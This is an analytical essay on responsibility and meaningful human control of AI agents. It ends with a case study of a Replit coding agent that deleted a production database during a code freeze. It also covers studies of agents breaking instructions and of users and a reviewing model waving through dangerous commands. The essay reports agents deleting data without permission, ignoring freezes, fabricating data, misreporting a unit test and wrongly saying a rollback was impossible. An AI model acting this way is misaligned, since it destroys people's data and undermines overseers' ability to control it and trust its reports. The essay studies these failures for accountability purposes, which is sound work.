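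The harm rate in the control is low partly because of the design. Wang and colleagues accept a control only if even a reckless agent cannot cause the harm in it, so the rate would be close to zero whatever the agent did. The comparison confirms the report's claim that the shared database led to the loss, but it does not show that the agents paid any attention to the database. An agent that ran the tests blindly in both versions would also cause harm in the original and not in the control.

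Their trial of warnings is better evidence on that point. After each tool's output, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests drop the production database. This reduced harm for all five models, leaving 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm remained when they restated the rule or gave only the fact without the consequence. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm remained at 83 to 98 per cent. These rates are so far above the overall ones that they presumably come from sessions already prone to go wrong. The agents had the rule but lacked the link between an ordinary command and its effect, which puts these cases closest to the misread facts in the table.

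Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that the team studied, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard. The replications test whether the reported cause can produce the harm, but not why the original agent acted as it did, because they use current models and cannot draw on the companies' logs. A replication that produces no harm is also weak evidence, since Wang and colleagues calculate that 15 sessions without harm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent, and 30 sessions with a rate of up to 11 per cent.

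None of this shows how common each kind of failure is in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. It counted a failure wherever a developer visibly objected to or corrected what the agent had done. A language model extracted the episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118.

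Agents broke an explicit constraint in 38 per cent of these episodes, misread what the developer meant in 27 per cent, misunderstood the project in 12 per cent and went beyond the stated scope in 10 per cent (an episode can count more than once). Tang and colleagues attribute 74 per cent of the broken constraints to a simple failure to follow the instruction. In another 5 per cent, the agent followed its default habits instead of the developer's request. One could call that following the provider's reasons, although some of these habits came from outdated knowledge that no provider would defend. In 44 per cent of the cases where agents misread the developer's meaning, the developer had left an important gap in the request, so the agent was never told the reason in words.

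These figures suggest that developers complain most often about agents not following instructions they received. But each episode is a single act that went against a developer's wishes, and nobody reran the sessions without the instruction, so the count does not show that the agents were unresponsive to instructions in general. Developers give many instructions and seldom comment on the ones an agent follows. The cause labels are also the least reliable in the study. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes agreed on the cause in 65 per cent of them. The method also misses any failure that the developer fixed without comment or never noticed, and these may include the most serious failures of control.

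### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Veluwenkamp's worry about impersonal reasons, which are the same for everybody, could undermine the first step of the test. If the folder again holds the only copies of the contracts, that fact is a reason against deletion for both the manager and the provider's engineers. An investigator could not list it as one's reason rather than the other's.

He saw three possible solutions. One is to deny that all moral reasons are impersonal, which means rejecting many forms of consequentialism. Another is to have the system track motivating reasons, the considerations that move particular people. Those reasons do belong to someone, but theories of responsibility are not about whether a person responds to whatever happens to move her, as an addict does. The third, which he found most plausible, is to assign responsibility by tracing instead of tracking.

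The test can accept his answer, because it is used to find where a reason got lost. The questions about knowledge and accountability can then settle who has to answer for it. Even where people's reasons coincide, an investigator can also separate their instructions by experiment. She can put the same sentence about the contracts in the manager's request, in the provider's standing instructions or in a document of unknown origin, and compare the results. An agent that obeys all three equally is responding to text regardless of who wrote it, which matters if somebody planted a document.

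There is another reason not to limit the list to good reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but whether the car should refuse is far from clear. The user's wishes belong on the list even when they are unwise, and someone then has to argue about how much they count.

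### Reasons that do not settle what to do

Kozlovski's own objection is that a full list of reasons, correctly weighed, often fails to single out one act. He starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. More information would not help, because the two cannot be measured in a common unit. If a system meets the tracking condition by identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and acting on the balance, it has nothing to track when the reasons cannot be weighed against each other.

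Kozlovski finds that none of the proposed remedies helps. Restricting the system to normative reasons fails because those are often the reasons that leave the choice open. Drawing explicit moral boundaries around what the system may consider removes some reasons, but the rest can still fail to settle the choice. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons could produce an answer if every reason had a number, but somebody would have to invent the numbers. Kozlovski imagines an officer whose software calculates the ideal response to a mutiny over unpaid wages. In such cases, he says, one can somewhat arbitrarily adopt a more precise version of the standard, or a person can commit herself to one option and so give herself a reason for it. He leaves open how either would work in a machine.

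The objection narrows the test but doesn't defeat it. Suppose the folder also contains two drafts of the same letter, and nothing the manager wants or needs favours one over the other. If the agent keeps a different draft on each rerun, that isn't a tracking failure, because neither deletion went against a reason. Deleting the only copies of signed contracts is a tracking failure, because every reason on the list except the wish for a neat folder counts against it. To find that an act went against a reason, we need to show that the reasons ruled it out, but not that they picked out a single best act. Kozlovski similarly concedes that, for deciding whom to blame, it may be enough to check that a decision did not rest on clearly wrong reasons.

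Some cases fall between the drafts and the contracts, where the reasons are close and the act is hard to undo. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should set escalation triggers in advance, which are conditions under which the agent must hand the decision back to a human. When she later inspects what the agent did, she also discovers choices that her instructions left open and can settle them for next time. Kozlovski notes that systems that hold back whenever reasons run out might be of little use if such cases are as common as he believes. A trigger that applies only to irreversible acts would limit an agent's usefulness much less. But it depends on the agent recognising that an act is irreversible, and the agents in the ROGUE-AI replications often ran a test suite without recognising its link to the live database.

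## Testing whether anyone understood enough to answer for it

Reruns can show that the agent in the shared folder disregarded the office manager's wish to keep her contracts, but not whether anyone foresaw the loss or could have. The tracing condition concerns people, so the evidence for it comes from training records, contracts, product documentation and the messages people sent one another before the loss.

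### Three questions for each person

The investigator first lists the people in the chain. Suppose the folder example has three: the office manager who gave the agent its task, the systems administrator who connected the agent to the folder and gave it permission to delete files, and the product manager at the provider who decided that the agent should finish its tasks without stopping to ask. The accountant who needs the contracts for an audit isn't in the chain, because he did nothing to build, set up or instruct the agent, although his reasons counted in the tracking test.

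For each member of the chain, the investigator asks:

1. What did this person know about what the agent could do and where it tended to fail?
2. What else could this person have learned, with reasonable effort, before the agent acted?
3. Did this person see, or have good reason to see, that others would hold them to account for the result?

The first two questions test knowledge and the third tests accountability. At least one person has to pass on both counts. Suppose the administrator knows that the agent sometimes deletes protected files but regards the records as the manager's business, while the manager accepts responsibility for the records but believes that the label protects them. Neither passes on both counts, even though the company as a whole has the necessary knowledge and someone who feels responsible. The manager would have passed if the administrator had sent one email explaining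 that the agent sometimes deletes protected files.

Tracing requires both in one person because it is meant to prevent harm as well as to help find someone to blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want there always to be people who are "capable and motivated" to stop unwanted outcomes. The administrator could have taken away the permission to delete but saw no reason to, while the manager, who had every reason to act, didn't know there was anything to prevent.

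### The programmers and the commanders

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapons example, knowledge and responsibility are divided in the same way between programmers and commanders. The commanders overrate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it. The example leaves out facts needed to determine whether this is a responsibility gap.

The programmers pass the knowledge test, but it is less clear how much reason they had to expect blame. If they knew how little training the commanders received, they could foresee that somebody would use the weapon in conditions it couldn't handle, and that people would ask why its makers had kept quiet. If the army had assured them that every commander would take a thorough course on the weapon's limits, their trust in the commanders would be much easier to defend.

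The commanders meet the accountability condition, so for them the question is what they could have learned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, of what a general would have to consider. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders can assess these things just because official procedures require it.

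So the case is a true gap only if the programmers could reasonably rely on the commanders' training and the commanders had no reasonable way to discover the weapon's limits. Otherwise somebody could have met both requirements. The example also omits whoever decided how much training the commanders would get. That person could have asked the programmers what the weapon couldn't do, and would have had trouble denying responsibility for the answer. In a company that uses agents, the person in that role is often the executive who approved the purchase.

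### The duty to check, and to make checking possible

Van den Hoven uses the term "meta-task responsibility" for the duty to check one's tools, such as a pilot's duty to check his collision-avoidance system. Pilots can override that system, but in a split-second emergency they have no time to find out whether the override works.

The administrator in the folder example could do the equivalent in an afternoon by looking up which files the agent's account can delete, trying to restore a deleted file, and running the agent on a copy of the folder. The manager may reasonably rely on him for this, as a pilot relies on mechanics, but she still has to ask whether anybody did these checks.

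Designers also have a duty to make such checks feasible, and the public record suggests that many agent builders give deployers too little information. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents to see what a reader could learn from them. They called a feature clearly visible when a reader could identify it from the document.

| What the reader wants to know | Documents that made it clear, out of 63 |
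|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| What traces it leaves for monitoring | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| Whether an independent check judges its work | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

A deployer who read these documents would learn a lot about what agents can do and very little about how to stop or undo their actions. The figures overstate the problem for buyers because 46 of the documents are research papers, whose authors had no duty to explain recovery to customers. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents rich in technical detail instead of a representative sample, and they don't claim that undisclosed controls are missing.

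Checking an agent's work can be possible but still take too much effort. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that checking must be easier than approving blindly. She cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. A provider that shows the user 2,000 changed lines and an "approve" button has technically made checking possible, but it can predict that few people will do it.

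### How much a person must be able to know

People can meet the tracing condition by being merely "in the position to understand" the system. That phrase could be read too broadly or too narrowly. Before giving drivers its Full Self-Driving Beta software, Tesla told them that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". That warning is too general to tell a driver what to expect. If it were enough to put drivers in a position to understand the system, any company could satisfy the condition by printing a disclaimer. Tesla's message was better where it named blind corners, crossings and narrow roads.

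If understanding an agent well enough to answer for it required foreseeing the exact failure, nobody would qualify. No one could have known that the agent would delete those contracts that afternoon, and the same instruction to the same model can lead to different actions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate tracing as a demand for proper moral and technical understanding, and say that nobody could have this of a thermometer whose mercury moved at random. That seems too strict for agents, because a person can learn that a thermometer is unreliable without being able to predict its next reading, and she then knows enough not to dose a patient by it.

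A workable standard lies between these two. A person was in a position to understand if, before the agent acted, steps fairly expected of someone in that role would have shown that the agent, as set up, could cause this kind of harm.

"This kind of harm" could mean almost anything, so it needs its own test. A description is specific enough if it points to a precaution. "The agent may make mistakes" is too vague to do that, but from "The agent can delete anything in this folder, and there is no other copy," the administrator could see that he should make a copy or remove the permission. He didn't need to know whether the agent would misread the label, lose the instruction from its context or obey a planted document, because either precaution covers all three.

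What we can fairly expect of someone depends on their role and the stakes. A professional who connects an agent to a company's only records should test it first. Someone who uses a shopping agent at home may trust the provider's plain description of when the agent asks before paying. If the provider buried that information, we should expect less of the user and more of the provider. A company can't lower the standard by giving the job to someone who knows nothing, because the standard depends on what the role requires. Whoever chose that person may also have to answer for the failure.

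This standard becomes stricter as knowledge spreads, which seems right. An administrator who had never heard of an agent deleting things had a better excuse in early 2025 than he would have at the end of 2026. But knowing from the news that agents delete things shouldn't be enough to condemn every deployer. The news doesn't tell an administrator what his agent's account can reach, so the investigator still has to ask what he could have found out about his own set-up.

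### What users turn out to understand

How much it is fair to expect of people is partly an empirical question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for research into whether drivers of automated cars are able and motivated to do their part when needed.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, applied both conditions to 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. For tracing, the researchers turned Tesla's instructions into three criteria: knowledge (staying alert with both hands on the wheel), capability (being ready to take corrective action) and moral awareness (keeping responsibility for the car). They found that drivers followed the safety rules inconsistently, differed in confidence, and behaved differently with Autopilot than with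 Full Self-Driving Beta.

These users should have been among the better informed, because the researchers found them through Tesla interest groups and Tesla had admitted people to the Beta partly on their safety scores. That makes the lapses more worrying. But the knowledge criterion measures obedience more than understanding. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing when the car will fail, or know exactly when it will fail and still let go on an empty motorway. The answers are also self-reported. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines such reports with behavioural measurements, which is a better way to find out whether people do what they say.

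An earlier analysis of the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), bears more directly on overrating. It compared how safe drivers felt with whether the car had done what they wanted. In all 37 mentions of feeling unsafe, the car had not done what the driver wanted. Of 54 mentions of feeling safe, 13 also concerned moments when the car had not acted as the driver expected. Feeling safe was therefore a much less reliable guide to what the car had done than feeling unsafe.

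The 13 cases include very different people. One driver felt safe because he kept a foot near the pedal to override sudden braking, which shows a good grasp of the system's limits. Another said the car took freeway turns better than he did. A third noticed the car moving into lanes that didn't look faster but turned out to be, and decided this had happened too often to be coincidence. He may have been right about lanes, but he was inferring the car's competence from a run of good results, much as the commanders might with their weapon.

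For coding agents, the best figures concern approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August 2026. A careful reader might also approve nearly everything, because most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that they engage more with a proposal they can weigh against their own aims than with a single line of code.

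Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands. By subtraction, 110 got past both the testers and auto mode.

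The company published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so people guarding a live database may do better. But half-hearted checking doesn't seem limited to the experiment, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission prompts switched off.

So under the tracing test, a log entry showing that the user approved a command proves who clicked but gives very little evidence of what she understood. The figures also count as evidence about the provider, because Anthropic now knows that its prompts seldom stop a dangerous command, and any provider that has read the results knows the same about similar prompts. Such a provider would find it hard to argue that the prompt had put the user in a position to understand what she was approving.

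The user sees fewer commands in auto mode, so she has to understand the risks before the session starts. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the reviewing model let 17 per cent through, mostly because it wrongly classified something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. A user who knows that advice and leaves auto mode running on a live database meets the knowledge requirement.

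### Scoring people by degree

Most people understand an agent only partly, which suggests grading their understanding on a scale. In driving research, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a "cascade model" that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control over it. It also describes a taxonomy, developed by Calvert and Mecacci, that sorts people by how close they are to the system. The 2025 Tesla study used this taxonomy to place drivers near the car's behaviour and the manufacturer further away, and drew its criteria for knowledge, capability and moral awareness from the taxonomy's account of tracing.

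A simple scale, invented here for illustration, could score a person from 0 to 3 on knowledge of the danger an agent posed and on accountability for it. For knowledge, 0 means the person had no way to find out about the danger, 1 that finding out would have taken unusual effort, 2 that reasonable effort would have been enough, and 3 that the person knew. For accountability, 0 means the person had no reason to expect blame, 1 that they had a weak reason, 2 that they had a good reason, and 3 that they had expressly accepted responsibility. A person needs at least 2 on both to pass.

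Suppose the manager never saw the agent's settings, the administrator could have tested the agent in an afternoon, and the product manager knew from trials that the agent sometimes ignored labels but had a contract that made customers responsible for permissions.

| Person | Knowledge | Accountability | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Systems administrator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
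| Provider's product manager | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each person's result is the lower of their knowledge (K) and accountability (A) scores, because a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. The result for the whole chain is the highest of these, or the maximum over all people of min(K, A), because one person is enough to meet the condition. Here the administrator meets it, with a result of 2.

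Averaging the two scores would give the wrong answer. In the weapons case, the programmers would score 3 for understanding and 0 for accountability, because they had been assured that accountability lay elsewhere. The commanders would score 1 and 3. Their average of 2 looks like a pass, though they didn't understand their weapon. Taking each group's lower score instead gives the programmers 0 and the commanders 1, so the chain gets a 1 and fails.

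Scoring still requires judgment. One could fairly give the product manager a 2 for accountability, because she chose the default that kept the agent from asking, and a contract doesn't stop people from blaming her for that. But the scale shows what the disagreement is about. Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, even proposes that no system will ever be described as fully under meaningful human control.

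### Blaming the nearest person

After the contracts disappear, the company will probably suspect the manager first, since she typed the request. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied this pattern in several well-known accidents and their press coverage. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's behaviour despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. John Naughton, in a column on his blog Memex, lists the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car as examples.

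Research on cars suggests that the pattern is common. Suryana and colleagues cite studies in which people held drivers of partly automated cars disproportionately responsible for collisions, even when the system's limits left the drivers little chance to respond. Their own Tesla study is open to a related criticism because it applies the tracing criteria only to drivers, on the ground that Tesla assigns responsibility to them. But anyone in the chain can meet the tracing condition, so evidence that drivers fell short does not show that no one met it. To show that, the researchers would also have had to apply the criteria to Tesla's engineers and managers.

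Investigators can guard against this by answering the three questions for everyone before drawing conclusions about anyone. It also helps to start with the people furthest from the act, whose part is easiest to overlook. The person nearest the act may still be at fault. For example, a user who switches off the prompts on a live system after a colleague has warned her of that risk may be the person who understood most.

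### Judging with hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easy to foresee. A report on the lost contracts will show the dangerous command by itself, but the manager may have seen it as the sixtieth prompt of the day, after fifty-nine harmless ones. Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands that look alarming in print, so an investigator should be slow to say that anybody would have noticed the danger.

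The investigator should judge each person only on evidence dated before the act. A warning on the provider's website counts only if it was there on the day the administrator set up the agent. The investigator should also look for warnings that no harm followed. If the administrator received one message about deletion risks, ignoring it looks careless, but if he received two hundred security alerts that month, the investigator should ask who expected him to read them all. A colleague who doesn't know the outcome can give a useful second opinion, preferably by reviewing several set-ups of which only one went wrong.

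Hindsight can also help the people involved. Once a loss has an intricate technical explanation, they can say that nobody could have predicted it. That may be true of the mechanism, but the standard is whether they could have predicted the kind of harm.

### Matching responsibility to power

Passing the test doesn't show how much responsibility a person should carry. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that the responsibility attributed to a person should match their ability and authority to control the system. Ability covers knowledge, time and the practical means to intervene. Authority is the right to intervene.

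A person may have the authority to intervene but not the ability, or the reverse. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an imaginary car whose driver must supervise constantly and take over when an alarm sounds, though the manufacturer advertises how well the car drives itself. The driver has full authority to brake, but after watching the car drive well for an hour, is less able to do so in time. An engineer on an agent project, by contrast, may be able to remove a dangerous permission in a minute but be forbidden to touch the customer's settings.

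The rule also corrects a weakness in the tracing condition. Suppose a tester at the provider reports that the agent deletes protected files and asks for a fix, but her boss refuses. She knows the danger and expects to be asked about it. Read literally, the condition could be met through her alone, even though she could do nothing more to prevent the loss. The matching rule moves most of the responsibility to her boss, who learned of the danger from her report and had the authority to fix it.

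In the folder example, the manager could stop the task but not change what the agent was allowed to do. The administrator could remove the permission to delete, but only for this company's folder. The product manager could have made the agent ask before deleting anything, for every customer. The administrator passed the test most clearly, but the product manager had the widest power, so an investigator who stopped at the administrator would miss the provider's share of responsibility.

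## The Replit agent that deleted a production database

Jason Lemkin invests in business software and founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he tried to build an application by vibe coding, which means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI agent write it. He used an agent from Replit, which also hosts the programs and databases its customers build. Replit was therefore the provider, and Lemkin was both deployer and user. The Stack, a technology news site, identified the models behind the agent as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so Anthropic was the model developer.

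Replit sold its agent to people who could not program. *Inside Replit's path to $100M ARR* (Poyar, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had made more than two million apps in six months without users writing a line of code, and that 100,000 of them were running in production. In July, Replit was promising the "fastest way to build production-ready apps" on its website, according to Dhaka Stream, and advertising "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget.

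### The trial and the deletion

Lemkin posted about the project on X, numbering the days. TechTarget dated Day 4 to 13 July and Day 8 to 17 July. He wanted a database of executives' contact details with advanced filtering and automatic additions to the data. TechSpot reported that he meant to reach a commercial standard using only plain English prompts. He later wrote in SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* that he was spending $8,000 a month on Replit.

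Evoke Security (2025), a security company, went through Lemkin's posts in date order. By 14 July the agent had overwritten the application's database without asking and had made up data more than once. The next day Lemkin began isolating each day's changes to protect the parts that worked. He also told the agent to observe code freezes, which are periods when nobody may change a program. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he wrote that he had gone back to work the previous morning "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He and the agent improved the core pages that day, and then it deleted the production database. The deletion therefore happened on 17 July, although the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the incident to the 18th.

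Lemkin declared a freeze and later returned to the project to find the records gone, according to a Fast Company article reproduced in a Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reported that the agent confirmed this and said it had deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr, which owned the data, later repeated those figures.

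The agent also replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed this at first, but the rollback worked, according to a post of his quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, credited Lemkin with restoring the data, while Fast Company credited Replit. Because the data was recovered, the AI-generated text in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is wrong to mention "permanent data loss".

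The Stack reasonably thought "production" was a rather grand word for a hurried pet project. Lemkin later wrote that the app never shipped, so probably no customers depended on it. That reduces the harm but doesn't affect the tests for control, because Lemkin wanted to keep the records and Masad also called the database a production one.

### When the agent made the fake records

Many outlets reported that the agent invented user records to hide the deletion. SFist (2025) wrote that it tried to cover up the incident "by fabricating reports and user data", and the OECD entry repeats this version.

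Lemkin's dated posts put the events in a different order. He was complaining about made-up data by 14 July, three days before the deletion. On 17 July, he wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues" with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a unit test (a check that one small part of a program works). TechTarget quoted that post before its account of the deletion. In his later essay, he again tied the fabricated data to bugs. He also mentioned a database of 4,000 fictional people, without giving a date. Some of those entries could have come after the deletion, but there is no dated evidence that any did.

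Only one false statement clearly followed the deletion, and it concerned the rollback. A simple explanation is that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, as Masad said, according to LatestLY. Without it, an agent could easily generate a confident wrong answer about recovery. Lemkin complained that the agent "hid and lied about it", in a post that Gizmodo quoted. He may have meant that it did not report the deletion until he asked. It did confirm the deletion when he asked, which is hard to reconcile with a cover-up.

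The fake records may have an ordinary origin too. Programmers often fill a test database with invented people so that a page has something to display. If the agent was doing that, which nobody has shown, the invented people would have gone into the same database as the real ones, because Lemkin's app had only one.

The order of events matters for judging who held control. If the fakes came before the deletion, they are not evidence that the agent was evading Lemkin's oversight afterward, and he had several days' notice that it changed his data without asking.

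### What Replit changed

Masad responded on 20 July in a post on X, which NDTV reproduced. He wrote that a Replit agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit did not yet claim to have a full explanation.

SaaStr described the faults and the remedies in more detail. Until then, a Replit app had used one database for both development and live data. The changes were:

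- Replit began to give each app separate development and production databases, with the agent restricted to development by default.
- It improved its checkpoints, which store the state of the code, the database and the conversation, and from which a user can restore a project with one click.
- It required the agent to search Replit's documentation.
- It started work on a planning mode, in which the user can discuss the project with the agent without risk to the code or data.

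Separating the databases is the strongest of these remedies because it protects live data however the model responds to an instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. It does, for as long as the user stays in it, if Replit built it to take away the agent's tools. If it only tells the agent to hold back, it is another written rule of the kind that had already failed.

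Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements". Tom's Hardware had reported that he would not trust Replit with further projects, but by 2026 SaaStr was running two of its own agents on Replit for about $257 a month. Masad had also appeared with him at SaaStr's annual event. Because SaaStr is still a customer, its criticism of Replit and of itself is probably more reliable than its praise for Replit.

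Replit has since given its agents larger jobs. In November 2026 it introduced Missions, in which a swarm of agents works towards a goal such as winning ten paying business customers "within the budget and boundaries you set" (Replit, 2026). During set-up, the software asks the customer questions, such as whether a paid pilot counts as a win. This puts some of the customer's distal reasons into the agents' instructions, which nobody did systematically for Lemkin. The boundaries will protect a customer better than Lemkin's freeze did only if permissions enforce them.

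### Why the freeze failed

Lemkin's proximal reason was that he wanted no changes for now, and his distal reason was that he wanted to keep his data. The two are easy to confuse because the deletion violated both, but the evidence on each is different.

Lemkin stated the proximal reason many times. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. When the agent replied to him after the deletion, it quoted a directive against "more changes without explicit permission". His question did not contain that wording, which is fairly good evidence that the directive was already in the agent's context, unless the agent had just read it in a project file.

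The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so it is also unclear what instructions the agent was working under when it deleted the database. He and the agent rewrote core pages on 17 July, so the freeze must have started later that day or allowed exceptions, and the public posts don't show which. SaaStr also wrote that a planning mode would have let it keep asking the agent questions during the freeze. If Lemkin was sending such questions, the agent may have read one as a request to find and fix a problem. A careful human contractor would have asked before touching the database, but a conflict between the freeze and an apparent request for a fix would make the deletion less bizarre than the headlines suggest.

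The freeze was only a written instruction. Replit's software did not remove any of the agent's permissions when the user called for a freeze, so the agent could still do everything it could before. SaaStr concluded that enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible" in Replit's architecture.

The evidence on the distal reason is weaker. By the agent's own account, which is poor evidence of motive, it "panicked" after database queries returned nothing and ran a command without permission. If the queries did come back empty, the agent may have treated the database as empty, which would mean it misread the facts as well as failing to follow the freeze. A rerun with a note that the database held the only copy of live records could have separated these two failures, but nobody has published one. The ROGUE-AI replication of the case shows that a written ban on changes does not reliably prevent such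 a loss when tests and live data share a database. It cannot show what Lemkin's agent responded to, because its agents had a bug to fix during the ban, and Lemkin may not have asked for anything similar.

Replit's choices could have made the agent more likely to delete the database, or they could have failed to stop it from doing so. There is little evidence for the first. Replit built the agent to make and repair applications, and until it added a planning mode, users could not talk to the agent without also giving it the power to act. An agent built for repair might well try to rebuild a database that appeared empty. Confirming this explanation would require the standing instructions Replit gave the agent and a record of the session, and neither Lemkin's posts nor Masad's statement includes them.

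Replit's choices clearly failed to stop the deletion. Masad and SaaStr agree that an agent doing development work could reach the live data. A single database is simpler for beginners, which is a valid reason for the design, but that reason concerns the product rather than Lemkin's records. Lemkin wanted to keep the data, but his wish had no effect on the one part of the system that could have guaranteed its safety.

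Lemkin had complained of broken freezes and overwritten data in the days before the deletion, so it was not an isolated failure. But he was frustrated when he used the word "constantly", and nobody counted the instructions that the agent followed. The evidence supports the conclusion that the system did not track his freezes reliably, but not that the agent ignored everything he told it, since it spent much of the same week building what he asked for.

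### The case for and against a tracing failure

Arguably, nobody in the chain understood enough to answer for the deletion. Lemkin did not know how Replit had arranged his data. "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database," SaaStr wrote. Lemkin had no engineer to tell him, and he later admitted that the agent had produced database designs he did not fully understand. His account of the project doesn't read like an engineer's, although Nolan's article introduced him as a software engineer.

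At Replit, knowledge and accountability may have been split as they were between the programmers and the commanders. The engineers who designed the shared database may have thought it suitable for prototypes and assumed that customers would decide what to store in it. The people who advertised "production-ready" apps may not have known how the database worked. Masad may have said that the deletion "should never be possible" because he had not realised that it was. Anthropic's staff had every reason to know that language models sometimes break instructions, but they did not choose which database the agent could reach.

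The argument fails if being in a position to understand is enough for tracing. Replit's staff could tell without an experiment that their agent could write to live data, because they had designed the product that way. They also did not need to foresee a panic or an empty query. Knowing that the agent could delete a customer's live records was enough to suggest separation as a remedy, which Replit began to introduce within three days of the loss. That speed shows that separation was feasible, but it is weaker evidence that anyone had seen the need earlier, since companies find engineers quickly once a failure is in the news.

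Masad is the clearest candidate for someone who could have met both requirements. Platformer describes a career in engineering, including a period running JavaScript infrastructure at Facebook, so he could have understood the design as soon as he asked about it. In an interview four months before the deletion, he told Poyar that Replit's users didn't write code and that 100,000 of their apps were live. He knew this and ran a company that calls its product the safest of its kind, so he had good reason to expect questions if the product destroyed a customer's data. His apology proves little about what he expected in early July because it came after the deletion, but the interview came before it.

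These are rough scores on the illustrative scale from 0 to 3. Each is a judgment from public evidence, and Anthropic's row is based on little more than its role.

| Person | Knowledge | Accountability | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Masad | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic's staff | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Masad's result is enough for the chain to pass, whatever score Lemkin deserves. Someone who holds the stricter view that a person must have felt responsible before the act could still find a gap. Nobody outside Replit can tell whether Masad or anyone else there felt responsible for the shared database.

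### The dispute over Lemkin's part

Lemkin's score for knowledge is uncertain because the agent's behaviour had warned him but he was misinformed about the product. By 17 July he knew that the agent broke freezes and had overwritten his database unasked. He needed no engineering knowledge to conclude that he should keep a copy of his records elsewhere. In his later essay he admitted "blind trust in the AI", with no fallback plan and no manual backups. But he believed that development work and live data were separate, so he could have taken the overwritten database for a damaged test copy. He was also paying for a product that its makers advertised to people in his position.

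The Stack was harder on Lemkin. It asked whether anyone should use an agent in a serious project without backups and a staging environment, and whether he was gullible enough to accept a model's output without reading the manual. The criticism about backups is fair, and Lemkin accepts it. The criticism about staging is less fair because Replit did not yet offer staging environments. Masad announced after the deletion that they were still "in the works". Lemkin could, however, have built the app on another service.

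The Stack found that Replit had stated in its quick-start guide that a rollback discards later changes, including "any database changes". Ten minutes with that guide would have given Lemkin good reason to doubt the agent's claim. But the same passage describes the rollback as affecting "your entire development environment", so a reader who thought his live data were stored elsewhere could reasonably wonder whether the feature applied to them. The rollback presumably worked because development and production shared a database, which had also exposed the records to deletion.

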